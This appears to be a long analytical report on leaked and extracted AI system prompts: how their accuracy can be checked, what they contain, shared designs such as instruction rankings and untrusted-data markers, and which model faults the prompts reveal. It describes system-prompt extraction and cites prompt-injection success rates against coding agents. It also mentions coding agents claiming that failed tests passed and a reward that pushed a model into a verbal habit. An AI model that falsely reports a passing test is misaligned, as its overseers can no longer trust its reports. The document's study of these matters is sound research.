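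When the original prompt becomes public, outsiders can compare it with the recovered version. After Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, the JustAsk team compared it with the prompts they had extracted in January. System Prompt Open reports an accuracy of 85–95%, without giving a formula, and lists the errors. One recovered prompt omitted only one forbidden command. Another added reasons that weren't in the source. A third omitted an instruction about thoroughness, and a fourth omitted two sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on coding style.

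The extractions were genuine, but the worst was badly incomplete. Comparing repeated attempts would be unlikely to reveal the gap, because the results would still match if the model left out the same two sections every time.

### 407 files from four collections

Most people who use recovered prompts take them from public collections. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis gathered files from four of these in June and July 2026, merged them into a corpus of 407 files from 62 vendors, and published their analysis that September as *Configuration, Not Conscience*. One of the collections belongs to Johnson, the Icelandic hobbyist, and another to Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks.

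Only 31 of the 407 files are official, all published by Anthropic. The other 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and Patsakis and colleagues say they can't verify whether those texts are accurate, complete or correctly dated. They therefore describe their results as facts about the documents, which may differ from what the vendors' models receive.

The researchers also looked for near-duplicates, since two collectors who independently obtain the same text support each other. They compared the five-word sequences in files from the same vendor and counted two files as copies if they shared at least 85% of all the distinct sequences in the pair. They kept files apart if the names showed different models, because Anthropic's prompts for an Opus and a Sonnet model released together can overlap by 97% and still be separate documents. They found 29 groups of duplicates, covering 66 files. The remaining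 341 files, 84% of the corpus, had no counterpart in another collection.

A match between two collections doesn't always provide independent confirmation, because both collectors may have copied the same post on X, or one may have copied the other, and the text alone wouldn't show it. A file without a match may still be genuine, since the collections cover different products and dates. For most of the corpus, the evidence is one person's upload.

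### Five prompts with an official counterpart

Anthropic's published prompts allow a better test, because the corpus contains both an official and a leaked version for five Claude models. Patsakis and colleagues compared the two versions by containment, the share of one text's five-word sequences that appear word for word in the other.

Suppose an official prompt reads "Claude gives short answers unless the person asks for more detail", and the leaked file has "user" instead of "person". The official prompt has eleven words and so seven five-word sequences, the first of which is "Claude gives short answers unless". Five of the seven include "person", so only two also appear in the leaked file, and containment is 2/7, or 29%. In a text of 3,000 words, the same change would affect five of 2,996 sequences and barely lower containment.

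Containment also depends on the direction of the comparison. Patsakis and colleagues measured how much of the official text appears in the leak. That share stays the same if the leaked file has another 10,000 words after the official sentence, but the share of the leak found in the official text falls to almost nothing.

| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Official text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
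| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Four of the five leaks contain most of Anthropic's text, which a model could hardly have produced by chance. There are innocent explanations for the differences. The software fills in some details, such as the date, when a conversation starts. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the page with that model's prompt, shows a placeholder for the date. Even a perfect copy of the prompt extracted with web search turned on wouldn't match the published page, because Anthropic doesn't publish that version.

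Containment doesn't distinguish between these explanations and a bad copy. For Opus 4.7, about 880 of the official text's sequences are missing from the leak. That could mean one missing passage of roughly 880 words or about 176 scattered one-word changes. Sonnet 4.6 is so far below the others that its leak may come from another version or date, or may be a loose reconstruction. Patsakis and colleagues mark it as an outlier but don't settle on a cause.

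The leaks also contain an average of 17,000 additional words, which are harder to check. Most of them concern tools, and Anthropic publishes nothing to compare them with. The containment figures are only indirect evidence that this material is genuine, since someone who copied the published part accurately probably copied the rest with similar care. A forger could paste the published prompt into a file and invent everything else, and the file would still score 100%. A leak that appeared before the vendor published its prompt and later matched it would be much harder to fake, so collectors would make their files more useful by recording exactly when and how they obtained them.

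### Is the text current?

Vendors can change a prompt without changing the model's name. Anthropic updated the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice after release, according to Willison, whose version history shows such edits. Most vendors' prompts have no such history, and a leaked file may carry only the date someone uploaded it.

Details in a recovered prompt can help date it. Fable 5's published prompt gives January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge, while Fable 5.1's gives June 2026 and adds a long rule against reproducing song lyrics. A file labelled "Fable 5.1" with the January date and no lyrics rule would be out of date or mislabelled.

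Successive leaks are a poor guide to how a prompt changes. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added or removed between one version and the next. In Anthropic's official prompts, the average was 1,319 words per release for Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus models. In a series of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049, more than ten times as high.

Part of the gap is probably genuine. The leaked prompts in the matched pairs are 6.6 times as long as the official ones, so we would expect a turnover of about 9,000 words per release if every part of a prompt changed at the same rate. Tool definitions may also change faster than rules of conduct.

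Some differences between recovered prompts can come from how people obtained them, because the sections for features such as memory vary with each user's settings. If one person extracts the prompt with a 5,000-word memory section and the next person has memory turned off, a comparison shows 5,000 deleted words, although Anthropic has deleted nothing. Comparing a prompt from the chat product with one from an agent also shows false changes. If an extraction puts sections in a different order, the comparison can count the same words as both removed and added.

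The largest change in the leaked series came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, when 9,959 words disappeared and 16,946 appeared. The leaked file for Opus 4.6 had 14,190 words, so about 70% of it was gone one release later. Over the same step, the official prompt grew by 859 words. Anthropic may have rewritten its tool instructions, but Patsakis and colleagues take figures like these as a sign that the leak record is unstable rather than that the product changed.

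### The Claude Fable 5.2 leak

The same difficulty affects a widely repeated comparison from November 2026. Its background is an earlier leak, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered in September in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026). Hours after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Pliny posted a text of more than 275,000 characters, with definitions for 46 tools. Anthropic's published prompt had about 27,000 characters, which Pliny said was only 10% of the whole. Some of his file was already public, though. The article presents a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog as a revelation from the leak, but Willison found a rule against drawing known characters, with Sonic as the example, in Anthropic's published prompt.

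Two months later the gap was much larger. 新智元's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) compared the 31,881-character prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5.2 with a 953,659-character text from Pliny. On these figures, Anthropic published 3.3% of the total. The article divides the longer text into about 196,000 characters of rules on behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 for 128 tools, and 428,000 for 44 skills, which are manuals for particular tasks.

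The ratio of 30 to 1 is calculated correctly, but it probably compares a coding agent's prompt with a chatbot's. According to the article, Pliny got his text from Claude Code. The published prompt is for the chat product, since Anthropic's archive omits Claude Code.

Pliny's text may not have come from Claude Code, or at least not from Claude Code alone. Many of the skills have little to do with programming, such as booking a restaurant by telephone, claiming expenses and renewing a prescription from a photograph of the bottle. That sounds more like Cowork, which the published Fable 5 prompt describes as a desktop app for "non-developers". The text is also surprisingly long, at roughly 240,000 tokens if each token is about four characters. In January, the Claude Code prompts that Zheng and colleagues extracted came to about 7,000 tokens, without tool definitions. Anthropic has since shortened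 them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, in which an Anthropic employee explains that the Fable 5 generation of models works better with fewer instructions.

A text of that size would also be expensive to send. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a developer would pay about $1.90 to have the model read the whole text once. Vendors can store the processed prompt and reuse it at a much lower cost, so the price doesn't rule out that the whole text is sent. But Anthropic designed skills so that the model normally sees a short description of each one and opens the full manual only when a task needs it. If the 44 manuals work this way, 428,000 characters of the file aren't part of the running prompt in an ordinary conversation.

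Without the manuals, about 526,000 characters remain, roughly 16 times the length of the text Anthropic publishes. The rules on behaviour, memory and safety, which are closest to that text in content, are about six times its length. Even these ratios probably compare text from two different products.

The article's claim that the leaked prompt has grown almost eightfold since Fable 5, from 120,000 characters, has the same weakness. The 120,000 figure is plausible, since it fits the 17,501 words that Patsakis and colleagues counted in their leaked copy of the Fable 5 prompt. But if the Fable 5 text came from the chat product and the Fable 5.2 text from an agent, much of the apparent growth comes from comparing different products.

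Wide repetition hasn't made the long text more certain. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, gives its length as 950,000 characters but credits Pliny, so both accounts rest on the same extraction. To confirm what the text is, a second person would have to obtain it from a named product and list the features that were turned on.

### Testing what the product does

An outsider can also test a recovered prompt by checking whether the model behaves as the prompt describes. In one example from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model is supposed to decline, because the character is Sonic, and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, the model offered the axolotl in almost the same words. A model without that passage would be very unlikely to suggest a skateboarding axolotl,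 so the published text was almost certainly influencing the product he used.

Most rules don't leave such an obvious trace, but a statistical test can detect smaller effects. A researcher accesses the same model without the vendor's prompt, usually through an API, and gives it the recovered prompt. She then sends the same questions many times to this copy and to the real product, and compares the answers. Suppose the recovered prompt tells the model to end medical answers by suggesting that the user see a doctor. The real product does so in 90 answers out of 100, the copy with the recovered prompt in 88, and the model with no prompt in 30. Chance could easily produce a difference of two answers but not one of 60, so the product is behaving as though it had the rule.

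For differences that are harder to count, such as tone, the researcher can convert each answer into a vector and measure the distance between the product's answers and the copy's. She then shuffles the answers between the two groups thousands of times, measuring the distance after each shuffle. If shuffling almost never produces a distance as large as the original one, the product and the copy are behaving differently.

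Comparing a product's answers with those of a model given the recovered prompt is better at ruling the prompt out than at confirming it. If the answers differ, the cause could be a feature block, a newer version of the model or a classifier rather than the recovered text. Matching answers show that the recovered prompt is good enough to reproduce the product's behaviour on those questions. It could still lack a rule about elections if the questions were all about medicine, or be worded differently from the real prompt but have the same effect.

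Detecting small effects also takes many answers. If a rule raises some behaviour from 50% to 60% of answers, a researcher needs about 390 answers from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rule raises it only to 51%, she needs about 39,000 from each. The method is therefore most useful for choosing between a few candidates, such as last month's prompt and this month's, with questions that target the passages where they differ.

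The comparison also requires access to the model without any text added by the vendor. Claude's API comes fairly close, since Anthropic's chat prompt doesn't apply there. OpenAI's API is less suitable if the company still inserts text of its own. If a vendor offers a model only inside its app, outsiders have nothing to compare with.

### Proof from the vendor

Outside tests can provide evidence that a recovered prompt is genuine or fake, but proof requires the vendor's cooperation. The easiest way for a vendor to cooperate is to publish a cryptographic hash of its prompt after every edit. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a text, and it changes completely if a single character changes. A researcher could hash a recovered text, and a match would prove that it was exactly the text the vendor had hashed, with nothing missing.

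A failed match would tell her very little, because one missing space would cause a mismatch just as a missing section would. The vendor would also have to hash the fixed template and each feature block separately, since the date and the user's settings make the assembled prompt different in every session. To prevent people from testing guesses against the hash of a short prompt, the vendor could include a secret random number in the hashed text, but then nobody could check a recovered text until the vendor revealed the number.

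A digital signature on the published text proves that the vendor approved this version and that nobody has altered it since. Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the model receives that text. xAI could have validly signed every file in its public repository, even though the repository lacked the line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

Hardware attestation can help users check which system prompt a deployed model is using. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner can't inspect or change while a program runs there. When the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature before it sends a message. If the program contains the system prompt, or accepts only a prompt with a particular hash, the user has evidence that this program is handling her conversation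 with this prompt at that moment.

How much attestation proves depends on what the protected program does. If the program assembles the model's entire input, attestation can show that the prompt is genuine, complete and current. If it only passes a prompt to another server that adds its own text, the proof doesn't cover what that server does. Outside experts also need to read the program, or at least the part that builds the input, because a hash of secret code proves only that the same secret code is still running. And everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protected area, which researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into on several makers' processors.

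A vendor can use attestation without making the prompt public. It could show the text to an auditor, who would check it and publish its hash. Users could then confirm that their conversations run on the version the auditor saw.

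## What do deployed system prompts contain, and which designs recur?

Most of the text in a deployed system prompt is instructions for using the model's tools. Rules about harmful content take up far less space, and many coding agents' prompts seem to have none.

Patsakis and colleagues made the largest count, using the same 407 files, most of them leaks of uncertain accuracy. They split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph, and a program assigned each block to the category whose typical vocabulary it matched best. All the words in a block counted towards that category, even if part of the block served another purpose. The researchers checked the program by sampling six blocks from each category.

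| Subject of the block | Share of classified words | Correct out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% | 4 |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 |
| Legal and copyright | 2.1% | 6 |
| Boundaries against injected instructions | 0.2% | 5 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 |

The program classified 35 of the 48 blocks correctly, or 73%. If the sample's error rates hold for the whole corpus, a third of the text it classified as being about tools is about something else, and the remaining two thirds make up about 39% of all words. Even if every misclassified word were about safety, safety would reach only about 37%, still behind tools. With a more realistic mix of errors, tools would lead by a lot.

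But the sample was only six blocks, four of them correct, so the program's true precision on tool text could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The check was also automatic and relied on keywords, so it may miss the same things the program misses.

Other evidence supports this. In May 2025 the blogger Drew Breunig found that nearly 80% of a 16,739-word Claude prompt that Johnson had extracted concerned tools. The description of the Google Drive search tool alone ran to over 1,700 words. Patsakis and colleagues also ran a standard readability program, which doesn't depend on their categories. The share of difficult words fell from about 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest, which makes sense if long prompts are mostly repetitive tool instructions in plain vocabulary.

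The conclusion that tools dominate is fairly safe, but the 58% figure is rough, and the order of the small categories could easily be wrong. The 0.2% for injection boundaries is the least reliable number. The sample suggests that the program is usually right when it labels a block as a boundary, but doesn't show how many boundary rules it misses. For example, if a paragraph about browsing includes one sentence telling the model to ignore orders on web pages, the program probably labels the whole paragraph as tool text.

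### The strictest rules

Patsakis and colleagues also collected 4,725 lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concern tool use, 478 file editing and code safety, 468 formatting, 121 copyright, and 56 harmful content. Because a line can belong to several categories, the nine they list cover at most 2,434 lines, and at least 48% of the emphatic lines fall outside all of them.

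These counts of emphatic markers partly measure writing style. Breunig quotes a rule from the Claude 4 prompt, "Claude refuses to write code or explain code that may be used maliciously", which is strict but has no emphatic marker. Vendors may also save capital letters for things their models still get wrong. If training already makes a model refuse most harmful requests, the vendor has less reason to put rules about them in capitals.

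### Chat assistants and coding agents

The corpus contains 155 prompts for chat assistants and 108 for coding agents. One person labelled each prompt by its general attitude, and put 152 of the chat prompts under caution or truth-seeking. Every coding prompt went under "operational", meaning it mainly explains how to do a job. Tool text makes up over 80% of the words in coding agents' prompts. Chat prompts average 5,630 words and coding prompts 3,878. The 18 app builders, products that create a whole application from a description, have the longest prompts on average.

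The difference comes from what the products do. A chat assistant may have to talk about medicine, elections or suicide with anyone who opens the app, while a coding agent's typical mistakes are overwriting a file or claiming that a failed test passed.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding. It reports that none of the prompts contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and that vendors leave this to training. That is too strong for Claude Code, because Zheng and colleagues recovered a security policy from its main prompt that supports authorised security testing but rejects destructive techniques, denial-of-service attacks and tampering with the software supply chain. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) also found a security policy, which appeared twice, word for word, in a copy of the prompt from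 the public download. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulated copy of Claude Code's source and may not have counted this policy as refusal language.

The published and leaked versions of Anthropic's chat prompts differ greatly in content. In the five matched pairs, safety policy averages 34.5% of the published prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while tool text averages 17.1% and 57.2%. The leaked versions still contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words against 1,060, because they are much longer. They also contain about 11,600 words of tool text, compared with about 530 in the published versions.

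### Configuration files or statements of values?

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is more like a configuration file (the settings a program reads when it starts) than a statement of the vendor's values. On this view, someone who extracts a prompt mostly learns how the product works. The researchers therefore recommend that security testers check tool calls and data handling as well as what the model refuses to say.

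Word counts don't measure importance. A chat prompt might have 2,000 words on making spreadsheets and one sentence forbidding the model to describe methods of suicide. Deleting the spreadsheet instructions would leave users with bad spreadsheets, but deleting that one sentence could lead to a death if training didn't make up for it. Patsakis and colleagues accept that a single sentence can be decisive. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, make the same point about the instruction "be harmless", which is very short but expresses a strong intent.

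Tool text also has to be long, whatever its importance, because the prompt must spell out details that weren't in the model's training data, such as parameter names the vendor's engineers recently invented. But the model learned a great deal about harm in training, so two words in the prompt may be enough to invoke that knowledge.

The measured share of a prompt devoted to identity also depends on the unit counted. Neumann and colleagues scored 1,309 prompts, mostly for custom GPTs, in segments about a sentence long. They found identity and role in over 25% of segments in general-purpose prompts and over 40% in single-purpose ones. Patsakis and colleagues counted words and assigned only 2.9% of them to identity. The different corpora may explain some of the gap, but so may the methods, because a sentence about a tool can also describe the model's role.

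Another limit of the comparison with configuration files is that a model interprets a prompt rather than executing it, as *Instruction Bleed* (2026) points out. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the editing tool's description says the tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. The warning may well lead the model to read the file, but the tool returns no error if it doesn't.

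Tool definitions work much like settings, because the names in them must match real code, while rules of conduct work more like instructions to an employee.

### The designs that recur

Vendors with very different products structure their prompts in similar ways. Most prompts open with an identity block, which tells the model what it is and often who made it. One Codex prompt began by telling the model that it was GPT-5.2 running in the Codex CLI. Without such a line, the model may name the wrong company as its maker, as eleven of the JustAsk targets did. The block can also set a tone. OpenCode tells Claude, Codex and Meta models that they are "the best coding agent on the planet", but its default prompt just describes a tool that helps with software engineering.

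Long prompts usually have named sections, often enclosed in HTML-style tags. The prompt for OpenHands, an open-source agent, has eighteen fixed sections with names such as Role and Security. Sections make a prompt easier to edit, and software can switch them on and off. Breunig wondered whether the tags help the model as much as they help the people who maintain the prompt.

The order of the sections also affects cost, because a provider can reuse a stored prompt only up to the first word that has changed. So Claude Code and OpenHands put fixed rules first and details that vary between sessions after them.

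A tool protocol consists of the tool definitions and instructions on when to use each tool. Claude Code's prompt, for example, includes an instruction to prefer a dedicated tool to a general shell command. Breunig noticed that Claude's chat prompt keeps the definitions separate from the instructions. He thinks this lets other products reuse the definitions, while the chatbot's own instructions cover cases like two colleagues who share a first name. Definitions take up a lot of space, so Claude Code starts with only a core set of its 43 tools and gives the model a search tool to find the rest.

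It is unclear how much of this a coding agent needs. Mason counted 1,490 lines in Claude Code's prompt, including its tool definitions, 298 in Codex's and 245 in Gemini CLI's. Pi, another open-source agent, has a prompt of 30 to 40 lines, and its users set nearly all policy themselves.

An order of precedence tells the model what to do when instructions conflict. Mistral's Vibe has seven levels:

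1. critical instructions, which nobody can override
2. the user's requests
3. the instruction file in the project
4. the user's own standing instruction file
5. the prompt's defaults
6. add-on skills and tools
7. outside data, which the model should treat only as information

Mistral's own text appears at both level 1 and level 5, so a user can change a default such as answer length but can't remove a critical rule.

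In another common design, closely related to Level 7, the software marks outside content as data. OpenHands puts text from the user's code repository between markers that label it as untrusted. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, does the same with tool results. It also alters anything in the results that imitates the marker, so that a web page can't use a fake marker to end the untrusted section early. Like other markers, these protect only to the extent that the model has learned to treat the marked text as data.

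Many prompts require approval before risky actions. Programmers use Git to save versions of their code, called commits, and to push them to a shared server. Zheng and colleagues found that the prompt for one Claude Code subagent banned destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. It also banned forced pushes to the main branch, which can overwrite other people's work. According to Barbaste and colleagues, nearly every agent in their study whose prompt mentioned Git in April 2026 was banned from making commits the user hadn't asked for. By July, Vibe's prompt had replaced this ban with instructions on how to commit, and Codex's newest prompts didn't mention commits. Still, no prompt let the agent push on its own initiative. Barbaste and colleagues think vendors had come to trust their models more. This is plausible, but their only evidence is the changes in the text.

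Enforcing an approval rule in code can make it much stronger. OpenHands prompts the model to rate the risk of each action, and the software can use that rating to decide whether to ask the user for approval. Because a model that has been fooled might rate a dangerous action as safe, OpenHands can also run fixed checks, such as one for commands that would delete a whole disk, and act on the highest risk rating.

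Worked examples show the model what a rule means in practice. One OpenCode prompt gives just "4" as the right answer to "what is 2+2?" Models can take examples too literally, as with Anthropic's skateboarding axolotl. Giving the reason for a rule may help in cases that no example covers. Vibe's prompt tells the model not to touch code it wasn't asked to change, and explains that redundant-looking code may be needed. A model that understands this could apply the same reasoning to a settings file.

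Several agents give their subagents fewer powers than the main agent has. The prompt for Claude Code's Explore subagent, which searches the user's code, prohibits creating, changing or deleting files. Other restrictions are built into the software. If an OpenCode user fully denies a subagent a tool, the software hides that tool from the model, so the subagent can't call it. The worker agents in one Claude Code mode get a fixed list of 16 tools, but they can still edit files and run shell commands. Even a read-only subagent can do harm if a malicious file misleads it, because it can pass a false summary to a main agent that can act on it.

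### Defences against injected instructions

Patsakis and colleagues checked a subset of 95 prompts for defences against injection, taking the longest prompt of each type from each of the 62 vendors. They searched for five techniques: telling the model not to disclose its prompt, ranking instructions by priority, marking outside content as data, telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in that content, and explicitly refusing jailbreaks. They found at least one in the prompts of 35 vendors (56%).

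Of the 35 vendors, 20 use only non-disclosure. Seven, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, combine three or more techniques, and six combine two. Notion uses only a ranking, and Vercel only marks data.

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret is hardly a defence against injection, because an attacker doesn't need to know the prompt to write a web page that tells an agent to forward the user's email. Leaving out such non-disclosure rules, at most 15 of the 62 vendors have prompt text that deals with injected instructions. Some of the others may use classifiers or permission checks outside the prompt, or may have phrased a rule in a way the search missed. The count also doesn't show how often models comply, since a prompt shows only what the vendor asked for.

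### Copying and convergence

Two prompts can be alike because one vendor copied the other or because both vendors faced the same problem. Patsakis and colleagues compared the 95 prompts by shared wording and by similarity of meaning. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.175 across all pairs.

Part of the system prompt of RooCode, a coding agent, is clearly copied from that of Cline, another coding agent. RooCode began as an open-source fork (a copy of the code) of Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also appear in Cline's. The figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy is 50%, and the sentence in its prompt that states the model's identity matches theirs except for the product's name.

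The system prompts for Devin and Amp, coding agents from two other companies, have a semantic similarity of 0.915 but share only 1.4% of their combined five-word sequences. Much of the similarity probably comes from the agents' similar work, because both prompts need to cover files, shell commands and tests, which raises the score whatever rules they contain. The score therefore doesn't show that Devin and Amp have the same safeguards.

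Barbaste and colleagues give a more specific example of convergence: six of their agents have similar but not identically worded rules against doing more than the user asked. They describe the six as independently developed, and the engineers who built them probably did run into the same habit in their models. But engineers also read each other's work. Comments in OpenCode's editing code credit Cline and Gemini CLI, comments in Hermes credit OpenCode, and OpenCode's default prompt still has phrasing from an early version of Claude Code. A vendor can also rewrite a rival's leaked prompt in its own words, so vendors may have borrowed ideas even where low overlap rules out large-scale copying of text.

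The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant have an intermediate containment of 40%. Both set out their defences against prompt injection in the same way, with the same ranking of instructions and a list of attack patterns. Patsakis and colleagues can't tell from the text whether one vendor influenced the other or both followed a common convention.

### Could a shared design carry a shared weakness?

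A vendor that copies a prompt also copies its gaps. If the original tells an agent to ask before deleting files but says nothing about sending them to someone else, every fork that keeps the passage has the same gap, and an attacker who finds it in one product has good reason to try the others. Vendors that arrive at the same design independently could also share a weakness. If many browser agents mark web text as untrusted, and their models sometimes ignore the marks, one attack might work on several of them.

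Products can also share a weakness because they run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input. An attack that works on two products with similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that the prompts cause the weakness.

Nobody appears to have directly tested the effect of shared prompt text. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates of 41% to 84% for 314 test attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot with several models, but doesn't attribute the weakness to shared wording. In *QueryIPI* (2025), one malicious tool description succeeded in 26% of attempts on average across five simulated coding agents, but the rate depended heavily on which agent was paired with which model. On Copilot, success fell from 85% to almost zero when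 the researchers switched the model. They attribute this to Copilot's unusual prompt layout, but the layout presumably stayed the same when the model changed, so it can't fully explain the drop.

A direct test would change only the prompt and keep the model and tools fixed. Researchers could collect attacks that succeed under Cline's prompt, then try them under RooCode's prompt and under an unrelated vendor's prompt that is about as resistant to attacks overall. If the attacks worked much more often under RooCode's prompt than under the other, the text it shares with Cline's would be the likely cause.

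## What failures do the prompts reveal?

Some rules in system prompts are so specific that somebody must have written them in response to something. A line about how to count the letters in a word, for example, suggests that the model had been miscounting. Vendors have confirmed a few such inferences, but not every rule in a recovered prompt reflects a fault in the model. Some seem to have come from a new feature, a competitor's embarrassment or a lawsuit.

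### The hotfix hypothesis

Breunig (2025) suggested that many of the odd instructions in Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7 were hotfixes, which are quick, temporary repairs, for behaviour that training had not yet removed. One instruction was to count letters or words step by step, and another was to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems.

If that was their purpose, the instructions should disappear once Anthropic has trained the next model, and the new model should behave well without them. Breunig checked this when Claude 4 came out. Its prompt was nearly identical to the old one, but all the hotfixes he had identified were gone. He asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", a question many chatbots had gotten wrong, and it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with the old problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for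 good answers during training.

All the fixes disappeared at once, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. One correct answer about strawberries is much weaker evidence, because by 2025 people had discussed the question so widely that the model could have learned the answer without getting better at counting. A less famous word would have been a better test. Breunig also doesn't report trying Claude 3.7 without its prompt, so it's unclear how much the old model needed the instructions.

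The Claude 4 prompt also added a rule against starting a reply by praising the user's question. Breunig links it to OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, which had become embarrassingly flattering about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to train against the same fault. If he's right, Anthropic may have added the rule only because of OpenAI's trouble, so the rule doesn't show that Claude flattered people. By June 2026 the rule was gone from the published prompt, and Fable 5's prompt has nothing like it.

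Anthropic has since confirmed that it uses prompts this way. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its report on the models' testing, Anthropic wrote that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with the problem and that it was working on a training fix for future models.

But some changes between releases are not repairs. Claude 3.7 had instructions to offer a web search if one might help, while Claude 4 had instructions to search immediately when a question was time-sensitive. Breunig thinks the most likely reason is that more people were using Claude for searches. Claude 4 also had instructions to use short variable names in code. He takes this as a sign that programmers were running out of room in the model's 200,000-token input. That limit belongs to the product, and training the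 model to behave better would not remove it.

### One rule through six prompts

Anthropic has repeatedly tried to stop its models from saying "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison documented that Anthropic removed the rule between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's archive shows what happened afterwards.

| Published prompt | Date | Ban on the three words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Yes |
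| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Yes, with a reason |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes, in the same words |
| Claude Opus 5, revised | 30 October 2026 | Yes, plus a list of other habits |

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of that model's page, explains that such words "come off as disingenuous" from a model that is supposed to be honest anyway.

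Willison presumed that Anthropic removed the rule in April because the new model no longer had the habit. When the rule reappeared in Fable 5.1's prompt, Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, called it a good example of a hotfix. He thought the habit was either hard to train out or reported too late. The rule looked new to him because he compared Fable 5.1 only with Fable 5. Anthropic had banned the same words seven months earlier, so a late report is an unlikely explanation.

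The habit may be hard to remove, or it may come back when Anthropic trains a new model. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 may also have had the habit, and Anthropic may have left the rule out for another reason, such as keeping the prompt short. The published texts fit all of these explanations, so a rule's removal is weaker evidence of a successful fix than it looked in 2025.

Another rule, against describing actions between asterisks as people do in role-play, disappeared at the same time as the word ban. It hasn't returned in the published prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, which is what we would expect if training had permanently solved the problem.

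Opus 5 had been in use for three months when Anthropic revised its prompt in October. The revision kept the ban and added instructions to avoid asides between dashes, sentences of the form "not X, but Y", and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". Anthropic was probably responding to the way the model wrote for real users. "Honest caveat" could be a side effect of the ban, if the model had stopped saying "honestly" and switched to the adjective.

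### Faults in the model and in the product

Outdated knowledge is the easiest failure to recognise in a prompt. In February 2026 the prompt for Opus 4.6 included a statement that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

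Training can fix this kind of error only until the next event. By July, Opus 5's prompt included a notice that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July. Willison thinks the notice is meant to prevent wrong answers about the episode. Other corrections matter more to users, such as the prompt's instruction to refer people with eating disorders to one helpline instead of another that has permanently closed.

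OpenAI's goblin rule is the best-documented example of a prompt revealing a verbal habit. Willison quoted the rule in April 2026 from the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* noted that it appeared there twice. A day after Willison's post, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained the cause of the habit.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

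OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same tasks. The habit spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, partly because OpenAI reused the model's output as training data. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added the rule to the Codex prompt.

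Breunig had proposed this sequence for Anthropic, and here a different company confirmed it. An outsider who read only the rule would have guessed correctly that GPT-5.5 talked about goblins too much, but would have been unlikely to guess that the cause was a reward meant for an optional personality in another product.

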